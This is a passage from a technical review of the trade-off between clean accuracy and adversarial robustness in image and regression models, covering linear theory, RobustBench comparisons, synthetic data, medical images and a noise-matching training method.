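Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, use the same formula for attacks under any norm. The sum of absolute weights appears here because this is an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

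Now consider a nuisance $x_n$ whose weight is zero, with the other weights at their best values. Let $g=\mathbb E[r\,x_n]$ be its covariance with the residual. Under ordinary squared loss, a small weight $t$ with the same sign as $g$ lowers the error by about $2t|g|$. Any covariance, however weak, therefore earns some weight. Under attack, the same step also increases $\|w\|_1$ by $t$. Per unit of $t$, the total change in $F$ is

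$$-2|g|\Big(1+\frac{c\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{S}\Big)+2\varepsilon\big(cS+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

The weight stays at zero if this is not negative, which means

$$|g|\ \le\ \varepsilon S\cdot\frac{cS+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{S+c\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}.$$

Because $F$ is convex, no larger weight can do better. The fraction always lies between 0.80 and 1.25, so the nuisance gets zero weight when its correlation with the residual is smaller than about $\varepsilon/v$, where $v$ is the nuisance's standard deviation. A nuisance that varies little compared with the attacker's budget therefore needs a much stronger correlation to get a nonzero weight.

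An example with invented numbers illustrates how much accuracy a model loses by being robust. The label is the sum of a signal, 100 nuisances each multiplied by 0.03, and noise with standard deviation 0.5. The signal and nuisances are independent, and each has variance 1. The attacker's budget is 0.1.

| Training | Signal weight | Weight of each nuisance | Clean squared error | Worst-case squared error |
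|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial | 0.95 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Here the threshold for $|g|$ is about 0.05. Each nuisance falls below it, and dropping one adds the square of its coefficient, 0.0009, to the clean error. Dropping all 100 adds 0.09, which is nearly all of the increase in clean error. As in the classification example, the damage depends on how thinly the information is spread across features. A single nuisance with a coefficient of 0.3 would explain as much of the label as the 100 weak ones, but the ordinary regression's worst-case error would be 0.37 instead of 0.73. Adversarial training would also keep that nuisance, because it would be well above the threshold. If the nuisances had no effect on the label once the signal was known, dropping them would not increase the clean error.

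The lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero, shows the same behaviour. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that adversarial training can be equivalent to the lasso or to ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. This holds when there are more examples than parameters, for a suitable budget and symmetrically distributed features. With more parameters than examples and a small enough budget, adversarial training instead fits the training data exactly and picks the solution with the smallest norm. The amount of data, as well as the threshold, can therefore affect whether a weak nuisance loses its weight.

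Tsipras and colleagues looked for the threshold in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. They expected a pixel to help under attack only if its average product with the label, $|\mathbb E[y\,x_i]|$, was at least the attack budget $\varepsilon$. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a cut-off that depended on $\varepsilon$. Choosing the features can replace adversarial training for a linear model, since a classifier they trained in the standard way on only the few pixels most correlated with the label was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

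### Trade-off curves for an attacker with a Euclidean budget

The exact zeros come from the $\ell_\infty$ budget. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ to the residual, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If the signal already has some weight, giving a tiny weight to a nuisance hardly changes this length, so there is no threshold of usefulness below which a nuisance gets exactly zero weight.

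*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the best possible trade-offs between clean and worst-case error for this attacker. The features are independent with variance 1, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise. For every balance between the two errors, the best weights are the true weights $\theta_0$ multiplied by a single number $k$ between 0 and 1. The optimal robust predictor therefore shrinks the signal and nuisance weights by the same factor, so its reliance on the nuisance relative to the signal doesn't change.

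For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and true weights of length $V$, the two errors are

$$C(k)=\sigma^2+(1-k)^2V^2,\qquad A(k)=C(k)+\varepsilon^2k^2V^2+2c\,\varepsilon kV\sqrt{C(k)} .$$

Varying $k$ traces the trade-off curve. For $\sigma=V=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formulas give these values:

| Factor $k$ | Clean squared error | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
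| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Shrinking the weights by a fifth adds 0.04 to the clean error and removes 0.20 from the worst-case error. Going from there to the most robust predictor adds another 0.19 to the clean error and removes only another 0.09 from the worst-case error. The clean error is flat around its minimum, so small departures from the best clean predictor raise it only slightly.

Noise in the labels produces this trade-off when the budget is small. The last term of $A(k)$ multiplies the attacker's reach by the size of the existing error, which noise keeps above zero. Without noise, the true weights make no clean errors. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, shrinking them then creates errors faster than it reduces the attacker's reach, so $k=1$ minimises both errors and the trade-off disappears. For larger budgets, the trade-off remains even without noise.

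These curves assume unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues found that with a finite sample, adversarial training can lower both errors at first. When there were fewer examples than features, moderate budgets reduced the clean error, because smaller weights meant less overfitting. With ten examples per feature, the clean error was nearly level for the smallest budgets and then rose quickly. As the number of examples per feature grows, adversarial training approaches the best possible curve, so the accuracy lost to robustness becomes easier to see.

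Dohmatob and Scetbon extended the analysis to correlated features and other norms. Up to constant factors, the most robust linear model minimises its excess clean error plus $\varepsilon^2$ times the square of the relevant norm of the weights. They call the excess clean error of that model the "free lunch" threshold. A user who accepts this much excess clean error can get the best achievable robustness, again up to constant factors, but still loses that much clean accuracy.

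### Which directions can be defended for free

Shrinking all the weights equally changes a linear regression model's predictions, but not a linear classifier's, because the classifier uses only the sign of its score. The trade-off that Javanmard and colleagues found therefore does not carry over directly to classification, where a trade-off arises only if some features are easier to attack than others.

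Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, build this difference into their block feature model. The label is the sign of $\theta_0\cdot x$, possibly with noise, where $\theta_0$ is a fixed vector of true weights. The features are divided into blocks, each with its own natural variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack, and the trainer can choose how strongly to defend each block. A matrix $\Sigma_v$ determines how far the attacker can move each feature within the overall budget $\varepsilon_g$, with larger entries allowing larger moves. A second matrix, $\Sigma_\delta$, does the same for the simulated attacks during training, so the defence can concentrate on different features from the real attack.

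Their two metrics, usefulness $U$ and robustness $R$, apply the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues to the true score:

$$U=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E\big[y\,\theta_0^\top x\big],\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,\theta_0^\top(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The attacker's best move has the same effect on every input, so the second metric simplifies to

$$R=U-\varepsilon_g\sqrt{\theta_0^\top\Sigma_v\theta_0/d}.$$

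Suppose two blocks of features have equal size and contribute equally to a noise-free label. Features in the first block have a standard deviation of 1 and those in the second 0.1, so the second block needs weights ten times as large. If each block's contribution to the score has variance 1, both have a usefulness of 0.56. Under an attack that treats all features alike, with $\varepsilon_g=0.2$, the first block has a robustness of 0.36 and the second −1.44. The second block's falls further because the attacker can move its features by twice their standard deviation.

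Tanner and colleagues derived exact formulas for the errors when the numbers of examples and features are both large. They split robust error into clean error and boundary error, as Zhang and colleagues did. With only one type of feature, the difference adversarial training makes to either clean or robust error shrinks to zero as the data grow, at least as fast as the ratio of features to examples. In that case the direction of $\theta_0$ minimizes both errors, and standard training finds it too.

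When the features form a robust block and a non-robust block, the choice of defence matters even with abundant data. Training that protected the non-robust block more raised clean error and lowered boundary error. Robust error fell only when boundary error dropped by more than clean error rose, and Tanner and colleagues derive a condition for this, which is always met when the attack is weak enough. Defending all features equally worked well, because the same perturbation has little effect on features that vary a lot, so the defence acts mainly on the fragile ones.

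Defending against attacks in some directions requires no such compromise. Tanner and colleagues compared attacks concentrated on directions perpendicular to $\theta_0$, which do not affect the label, with attacks concentrated along $\theta_0$. In the first case, a strong enough defence removed the boundary error completely, leaving robust error equal to clean error, because the classifier only had to stop responding to those directions. In the second case, the defence weakened the classifier's use of information it needed, so robust error was lowest at an intermediate training strength, which the trainer would have to find by validation.

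In the one-example regression of Ranade and Sahai, the nuisance weights came from a shortage of data, and removing them would have reduced both the sensitivity and the clean error. A linear model can also ignore the nuisance without losing accuracy under screening, where the label depends on the signal alone, because $\theta_0$ then gives the nuisance no weight even if it is correlated with the signal. Under direct influence, $\theta_0$ does give the nuisance weight, so ignoring it lowers accuracy.

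## The trade-off in trained networks

The most robust image classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary photographs than the best standard ones, although their clean and robust accuracy have both risen. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with networks trained in the standard way. The table gives the most robust entry for each test and the highest clean accuracy of any standard network in the comparison. The last column averages the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, over all entries whose exact architecture also has a published standard accuracy.

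| Test | Most robust entry, clean | Most robust entry, robust | Best standard network, clean | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 |

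Standard networks have almost no robust accuracy at these budgets. In late 2020, RobustBench listed a standard WideResNet-28-10, a widened residual network, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 tests. The best robust entry at 8/255 had 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy, and the network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% and 44.04%.

The newest RobustBench entries in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a transformer with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of the top entry in the table, and its robust accuracy is almost the same. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports 82.45% clean accuracy, seven points above the top entry, and 44.07% robust accuracy.

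### Choosing the standard network for comparison

How much accuracy a robust network appears to lose depends on the standard network it is compared with. The transformer's clean accuracy is 3.7 points below the best standard result on CIFAR-10, but a point above that of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the transformer also had a different architecture and millions of synthetic training images. The best test would be to train the same network on the same images with and without attacks. Bunzel took his standard accuracies from published papers and model collections, and left a comparison under one protocol to future work.

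About half of his architecture matches use a related network because no standard accuracy was available for the exact one. For example, he compares robust WideResNet-70-16 networks with a standard WideResNet-40-8, which is smaller and probably less accurate than a standard WideResNet-70-16 would be. That makes the loss look too small, so the table uses only exact matches. The 91.00% for ImageNet makes the loss look too large, because it belongs to CoCa, a model trained on images and text that the comparison lists among networks without extra data. For a network trained on ImageNet alone, the average loss of 8.5 points within the same architecture is a better guide.

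### Separated classes allow a classifier that is accurate and robust

The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues that forces a trade-off assumes that the classes overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either. Classes of photographs may not overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found them larger than the usual attack sizes. It also proved that if every two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that makes no errors, even under attacks of size $r$.

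The classifier assigns an input to the nearest class,

$$g(x)=\arg\min_c\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(c)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal X^{(c)}$ is the set of all possible inputs of class $c$. A clean cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from everything else. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer does not change. The paper also built neural networks with high clean and robust accuracy on some of the datasets, as a demonstration that networks can represent such a classifier.

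Photographs easily meet the separation condition in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With a budget of 8/255, two CIFAR images are separated if at least one of their 3,072 colour values differs by more than 16/255. Separation in a finite set of images also does not prove that all possible images of cats and dogs are separated. The result therefore makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that overlap between classes explains most of the lost accuracy.

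The theorem also does not provide a way to learn the classifier. Computing $g$ requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only some of them. The nearest training image is a poor substitute, because a new photograph of a cat can be much further than $r$ from every cat in the training set and closer to one of the dogs. The paper notes that $g$ and the nearest-neighbour classifier coincide only with infinite data or when the full classes are known.

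### How a shortage of data can cause the loss

Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed that finite data can make robust training less accurate even when one predictor is both accurate and robust. A small regression with invented numbers illustrates how. The label equals the first of three input values, and the training set has one example, (1, 1, 0), with label 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit this example, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

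Now suppose that an allowed perturbation raises the second and third values together. Robust training adds the perturbed copy (1, 2, 1), also with label 1, and the smallest weights that fit both examples are (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The perturbation no longer affects the prediction, but the model now gives weight to the third value. If the three values are independent on new data, with mean zero and variances of 1, 1 and 9, the clean squared error rises from 0.50 to 1.22. The true weights, (1, 0, 0), make no errors with or without the perturbation, and either method would learn them from enough varied examples.

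In this example, the perturbed copy is correctly labelled and the true rule fits it. The clean error rises because the training data leave other weights undetermined, and the added constraint changes the values gradient descent gives them. This increase in error would disappear with more data, unlike the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

However, more data may be hard to get, and robustness can require much more of it than clean accuracy does. The table shows the difference in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues (2018), where the weights are the average of the training examples. The table is for 3,072 features with means of 1 or −1, noise with a standard deviation of 7.4 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25.

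| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 31% |
| 5 | 98% | 74% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% |

Five examples are enough to reach 98% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy is still much lower. A dataset can therefore be large enough for standard training but too small for robust training, although this model does not explain why clean accuracy falls.

### What synthetic images and larger networks bought

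If a shortage of data causes much of the trade-off, adding images should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images when training a transformer, ViT-B/2, on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. They drew the synthetic images from a set of 50 million made by a diffusion model. The robust accuracies below are against a 40-step projected gradient descent attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

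| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points between the first row and the fourth, with the same network and loss function. This is good evidence that much of the accuracy lost in such networks is due to a shortage of training images. But some of the gain is probably ordinary protection against overfitting, because transformers need more data than convolutional networks, and standard training on the small original set would also give lower accuracy.

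The weight that TRADES puts on robustness also mattered less with many training images than in the original experiments, where changing it moved clean accuracy by almost ten points. When Wu and colleagues lowered this weight from 6 to 3, clean accuracy rose from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.31%. Lowering it to 2 added another 0.86 points of clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy by 0.09 points. They did not test the very small weights at which Zhang and colleagues had found the largest losses of robustness, so a steeper trade-off may still exist there.

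Larger networks and longer training also helped. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/2 had a robust accuracy of 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Clean accuracy rose in every case. The order of training may also contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a period of standard training before adversarial training raises clean accuracy at comparable robustness and reduces computation by 8–25%.

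*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training. They predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as networks and datasets grow. A network from this work was still the top CIFAR-10 entry in the ranking used by *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), while Bunzel puts first a network with the same architecture and a later modification.

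Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer show their original class. The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the correct label. If it does change the label for about a tenth of the images, a network with 75% robust accuracy is about 15 points below the human level rather than 25. To score well above 90%, a network would have to give some images labels that people consider wrong.

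This finding is consistent with the measured separation between classes. Two real photographs can be far apart even though a perturbed version of one no longer looks like its class. The nearest-class classifier would still give the perturbed image its original label, so it would count as perfectly robust on the benchmark even though people would no longer give the image that label. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a fault in the benchmark's perturbation budget, and better training cannot and should not remove that part.

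Evidence from other kinds of attack suggests that model size and data quality matter more than the amount of data. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used six types of black-box perturbation, which do not require access to a network's gradients. A tenfold increase in data reduced the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. Some self-supervised models trained on carefully selected images did better than models trained on much larger but less selective collections. These rates do not transfer directly to AutoAttack, whose gradient-based attacks are usually much stronger.

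### Inserting pixels that carry no information

The steep directions that attackers exploit may contain nothing useful for classification. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and filled every gap in every image with the same value. In the main experiment the grid was five times as wide and as high as the original image, so 24 of every 25 pixels were filler. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

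Attacks within a budget of 8/255 on the enlarged image reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Bai and colleagues then reset the filler pixels of the attacked images to their constant value but kept the changes to the original pixels. Accuracy under AutoAttack recovered to 86.25%, so the changes to the filler had caused most of the drop, even though the attacks could also change every original pixel by up to 8/255.

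Constant pixels contain no information about the label, so no useful feature depends on them alone. The network was still very sensitive to them, because standard training includes no examples in which they change. Removing that sensitivity did not reduce clean accuracy, which stayed at 95.63% with the reset in place. This part of the fragility is therefore not a necessary consequence of using predictive features.

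The results do not establish Bai and colleagues' further claim that the gain in accuracy comes from the steep response to the filler and causes the fragility. The ordinary network already had a robust accuracy of only 0.01% under AutoAttack, so it had almost no robustness to lose. In other versions of the experiment, the filler raised clean accuracy but was not the main weakness. With a grid twice as wide and twice as high, clean accuracy was 95.13%, and resetting the filler left accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.00% because changes to the original pixels were enough to fool the network.

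The gain may also have a simpler explanation. The network's first layer skips every other position, which discards detail from a 32-by-32-pixel image but much less from an enlarged one. The unmodified network's accuracy of 90.47% is low for this architecture, since Bunzel gives a standard accuracy of 93.02%.

The recovery to 86.25% does not mean that resetting the filler is a good defence, because the attacks did not take the reset into account. An attacker who knew about it would look for changes to the original pixels that work without the filler. Even a simpler attack with only ten steps left accuracy at 60.02% after the reset, well below the figure for AutoAttack.

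### Non-robust features in biomedical images

A non-robust feature can become more or less useful when the images change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, using five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. They first repeated the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, training networks on the relabelled images and testing them on the original test images. Balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, leaked robust cues may have contributed to these accuracies, but they are high enough that the images very likely contain useful non-robust features.

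Mouton and colleagues then compared standard training with TRADES at a budget of 4/255. They tested both networks on the ordinary test images and on MedMNIST-C, which alters those images with noise, blur, compression, changes of contrast and other corruptions. These are the balanced accuracies for two of the datasets:

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary test images | MedMNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
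| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, but raised accuracy on the corrupted images for all of them except PneumoniaMNIST. The gain on OctMNIST was 33 points. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the standard ones fell to 0.04% or less.

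The networks trained only on non-robust features also lost most of their accuracy on corrupted images, again except on PneumoniaMNIST. This supports Mouton and colleagues' explanation that the standard networks lose accuracy because they rely on non-robust features. But adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, and the averages could hide corruptions on which it lowers accuracy, as it did with fog on CIFAR-10. The networks were also trained without corrupted images, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that suitable augmentation might shrink the difference. They also acknowledge that images from another hospital would be a more realistic test than artificial corruptions.

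Accuracy on the original test set would be a poor guide for a hospital choosing between the standard and adversarially trained networks if its scanner adds noise or blur. The standard network is more accurate only while new images resemble the training images. The accuracy lost in adversarial training can therefore matter less than the benchmark suggests, though how much less depends on how the new images differ.

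### Photographs on which the robust network does better

A robust network with lower clean accuracy than a standard one still classifies some unmodified photographs better. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to compare a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The standard network was right and the robust network wrong on 5,002 images (10.00%), and the reverse was true for 2,140 (4.28%). The difference between these two groups is the 5.7-point loss in accuracy from adversarial training. Choosing the better network for each image would give 80.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the standard network alone, but nobody could choose perfectly without knowing the labels.

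Zhang and colleagues argue that the 2,140 images contain natural jammers, which are non-robust features that point to the wrong class even without an attacker. Filtering out high frequencies made the standard network correct on 31.8% of these images, or about 680. On the much larger set of images that both networks had originally classified correctly, the filter reduced the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%, a loss of about 4,900 correct answers.

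The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard network was wrong about all 2,140 images by definition, so no change could lower its accuracy on them. If many of these images lie close to a decision boundary, even an irrelevant change will correct some of them. Cropping 2% of the image supports this reading, since it removed 738 images from the group, about a third, and added 873 others, leaving the group's size nearly the same.

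To test whether the high frequencies alone cause the wrong label, Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the jammed image's wrong label to only 0.17% of these combinations. They conclude that the high frequencies cause errors only in combination with the rest of their own image. By contrast, new networks learned about a class from the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues even when these were added to unrelated images.

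Which images are affected also depends heavily on the pair of networks. Groups defined with different architectures usually shared less than 15% of their combined images, so most jammed images are not inherently misleading. Two standard networks trained from different random initializations would also disagree about some images. Counting the images that one of them misclassifies and the other gets right would show how much of the 4.28% is due to robustness rather than ordinary variation between networks.

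## Reducing sensitivity in the worst direction and in all directions

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, which takes several extra passes through the network at every step. Random noise is cheaper and tests all directions instead of the worst one. Rajput proposes a method called PMH, which adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the input and penalises the encoder for how far its representation moves:

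$$\mathbb E\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|^2,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Minimising this term makes the representations of the clean and noisy copies match.

### Why the noise must be equal in all directions

For small noise, the representation moves by about $J\delta$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variance of the noise on each input value and the covariance for each pair. Then

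$$\mathbb E\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|^2\approx\mathbb E\big[\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(J^\top J\,\Sigma\big),$$

$$\text{and if }\Sigma=\sigma^2I,\quad \mathrm{tr}\big(J^\top J\,\Sigma\big)=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Rajput's Proposition 5 adds that no other covariance gives the second line for every encoder. An encoder that copies one input value has a penalty equal to the variance of the noise on that value, so every variance must be $\sigma^2$. An encoder that adds two input values has $\|J\|_F^2=2$, and its penalty is $2\sigma^2$ plus twice the covariance of the two noises, so that covariance must be zero. The proof restricts only the covariance. Rajput describes Gaussian noise as the only choice, but adding $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each value at random gives the same penalty when $\sigma$ is small.

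Of the two linear models of the cat's outline and the ripple, model A outputs five times the outline, and model B outputs three times the outline plus four times the ripple. Equal noise on both features gives each model a penalty of $25\sigma^2$, although only B uses the ripple. Noise on the ripple alone would give A no penalty and B a penalty of $16\sigma^2$.

The same limitation appears in the linear-Gaussian model that Rajput uses for his theorem. There the label is the signal plus $\rho$ times the nuisance plus noise, and signal and nuisance are independent with variance 1. For a linear prediction with weights $w$, matching adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, which is ridge regression. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the matching term, the best weights are

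$$w_{\text{signal}}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda\sigma^2},\qquad w_{\text{nuisance}}=\frac{\rho}{1+\lambda\sigma^2}.$$

Matching shrinks the signal and nuisance weights by the same factor, as the attacker with a Euclidean budget did in the analysis by Javanmard and colleagues. Rajput estimates the loss of accuracy by assuming, in his Corollary 3, that the matched encoder drops the nuisance and keeps the signal intact, which would raise the squared error by exactly $\rho^2$. But equal noise does not make the encoder drop only the nuisance. With $\rho=0.3$ and $\lambda\sigma^2=0.25$, the weights fall from 1 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.24, and almost all of the added error comes from the weaker signal.

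### Older penalties and noise augmentation

Researchers penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian well before Rajput. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the penalty to the network's classification function in a second phase of training, after ordinary training had reached high test accuracy. The method could therefore also improve existing pretrained networks. The penalty increased robustness to attacks, and combining it with adversarial training increased robustness further. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) recommends such a penalty for any architecture or task and reports significant gains against both random and adversarial perturbations "without severely degrading generalization properties on clean data". Matching applies the idea to intermediate representations and replaces the derivatives with one extra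 forward pass. Rajput puts the training time at about 1.3 times that of standard training.

Noise augmentation is older still and needs no penalty term: the network simply trains on noisy copies with their original labels. In linear regression the result is the same, because

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\delta))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(y-w\cdot x)^2\big]+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

In a deep network, augmentation discourages a change in the representation only if the change affects the loss on the label, whereas matching also discourages changes that the decoder ignores. A fair test of matching therefore needs a comparison network trained with the same noise but without the matching term.

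### The vision-transformer experiment

Rajput included that comparison in his main experiment, which trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10. Two-view training sums the ordinary losses on a clean image and a copy with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.1$. Matched training adds the matching term to this sum, capped at 30% of the task loss. The adversarially trained network used 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. A fifth network used virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small perturbation that most changes the network's output and penalises that change, without using the label.

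Rajput's layout score, TDI, divides the typical distance between representations within a class by the distance between the class centres. A lower score means tighter, better separated classes. The accuracies in the table are for a linear classifier fitted to the transformer's last block. The Jacobian norm is an estimate from small changes to 50 input values.

| Training | TDI, clean images | Jacobian norm | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise of 0.1 |
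|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.093 | 34.58 | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Virtual adversarial | 1.276 | 5.01 | 78.8% | 67.6% |
| Two-view | 1.074 | 13.09 | 78.7% | 73.7% |
| Matched | 0.904 | 8.08 | 79.6% | 72.9% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.336 | 2.91 | 67.3% | 63.8% |

Adversarial training produced the smallest Jacobian norm and the worst layout. Its TDI averaged 1.353 over three random seeds, with a spread of 0.020, so its disadvantage is probably not an accident of one run. Most of the other figures come from a single seed. The disadvantage disappears, however, when the images are noisy. At a noise level of 0.1, TDI was 1.462 for the adversarially trained network and 1.584 for the standard one, while matched training still had the lowest score, 1.050.

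The first version of the preprint introduced the name Trajectory Deviation Index (TDI) and defined it as how far noise moves a network's representation, relative to the representation's size. That quantity must be zero when there is no noise, but the tables gave 1.093 for the standard network without noise. The revision describes TDI as a score of how classes are laid out. The difference matters because Rajput's theorem is about how far representations move, and a network can have loosely grouped classes without being sensitive to small changes.

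### What the matching term added

Most of the benefit came from training on noisy copies. In a test of the complete networks, clean accuracy was 80.9% with two-view training and 80.6% with matched training. At a noise level of 0.1, two-view training reached 74.9% and matched training 75.6%, compared with 53.3% for standard training. Matched training was 1.8 points better on blurred images and slightly worse on darkened and reduced-contrast images. Differences this small, from single runs, do not establish an advantage for either method. The matching term lowered TDI from 1.074 to 0.904, so it changed the layout of the classes much more than robustness.

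The results for virtual adversarial training are another reason not to treat TDI as a measure of robustness. It produced a worse layout than standard training, but the complete network was more accurate under noise: 74.9% versus 66.9% at a noise level of 0.05, and 55.0% versus 53.3% at 0.1.

The size of the training noise affected robustness in a way that the Jacobian does not explain. Matched networks trained at $\sigma=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.20$ both had a clean accuracy of about 81%, but at a noise level of 0.2 the first scored 46.1% and the second 69.1%. In the small-noise approximation, a larger $\sigma$ only multiplies the penalty, and the cap limits the penalty to a fixed share of the task loss. The second network more likely did better because it had trained on noise of that size.

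The standard baseline also makes the gains look larger than they would against a well-tuned network. This baseline, a small transformer, reached only about 70% on clean images, and adding noisy copies raised this by ten points, which suggests that it was overfitting. Rajput calls the setting "deliberately stressful". He also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at a noise level of 0.1 rose from 40.0% with standard training to 80.4% with matching. The standard ResNet-18 reached 87.2% on clean images, which is also low for its architecture.

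Rajput tested the transformers only with a one-step attack. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 44.7% with two-view training and 45.3% with matched training, a difference much smaller than the three-point variation between repeated runs. The standard network had 44.5% accuracy, only three points less than at 1/255. Stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 networks to almost zero at this budget, so the one-step attack was probably too weak to find most adversarial examples. Rajput treats adversarial robustness as outside the scope of his method, and without tests using PGD or AutoAttack, the experiment can't show whether matching or adversarial training is the better defence.

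His main comparison covers seven tasks and ranks matching first on five of them, but it leaves out two-view training. A more detailed table includes two-view training for one of those five tasks, chest X-rays. Across 11 alterations such as noise, rotation and blur, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 86.4% with two-view training, 84.2% with standard training and 83.3% with matching. For the worst alteration, matching was more accurate than standard training (74.2% against 62.5%), but two-view training alone was more accurate still, at 78.8%.

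A stable representation did not guarantee accurate predictions either. When the task was to locate people's joints in photographs, hiding 30% of the picture moved the matched network's representation less than a quarter as far as the standard network's. Yet with 40% hidden, the matched network located 29.1% of the joints correctly and the standard one 41.3%. Rajput's explanation is that Gaussian noise is too unlike missing regions, and that the standard network's pretraining probably included images with hidden regions.

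### Does adversarial training have to keep the nuisance?

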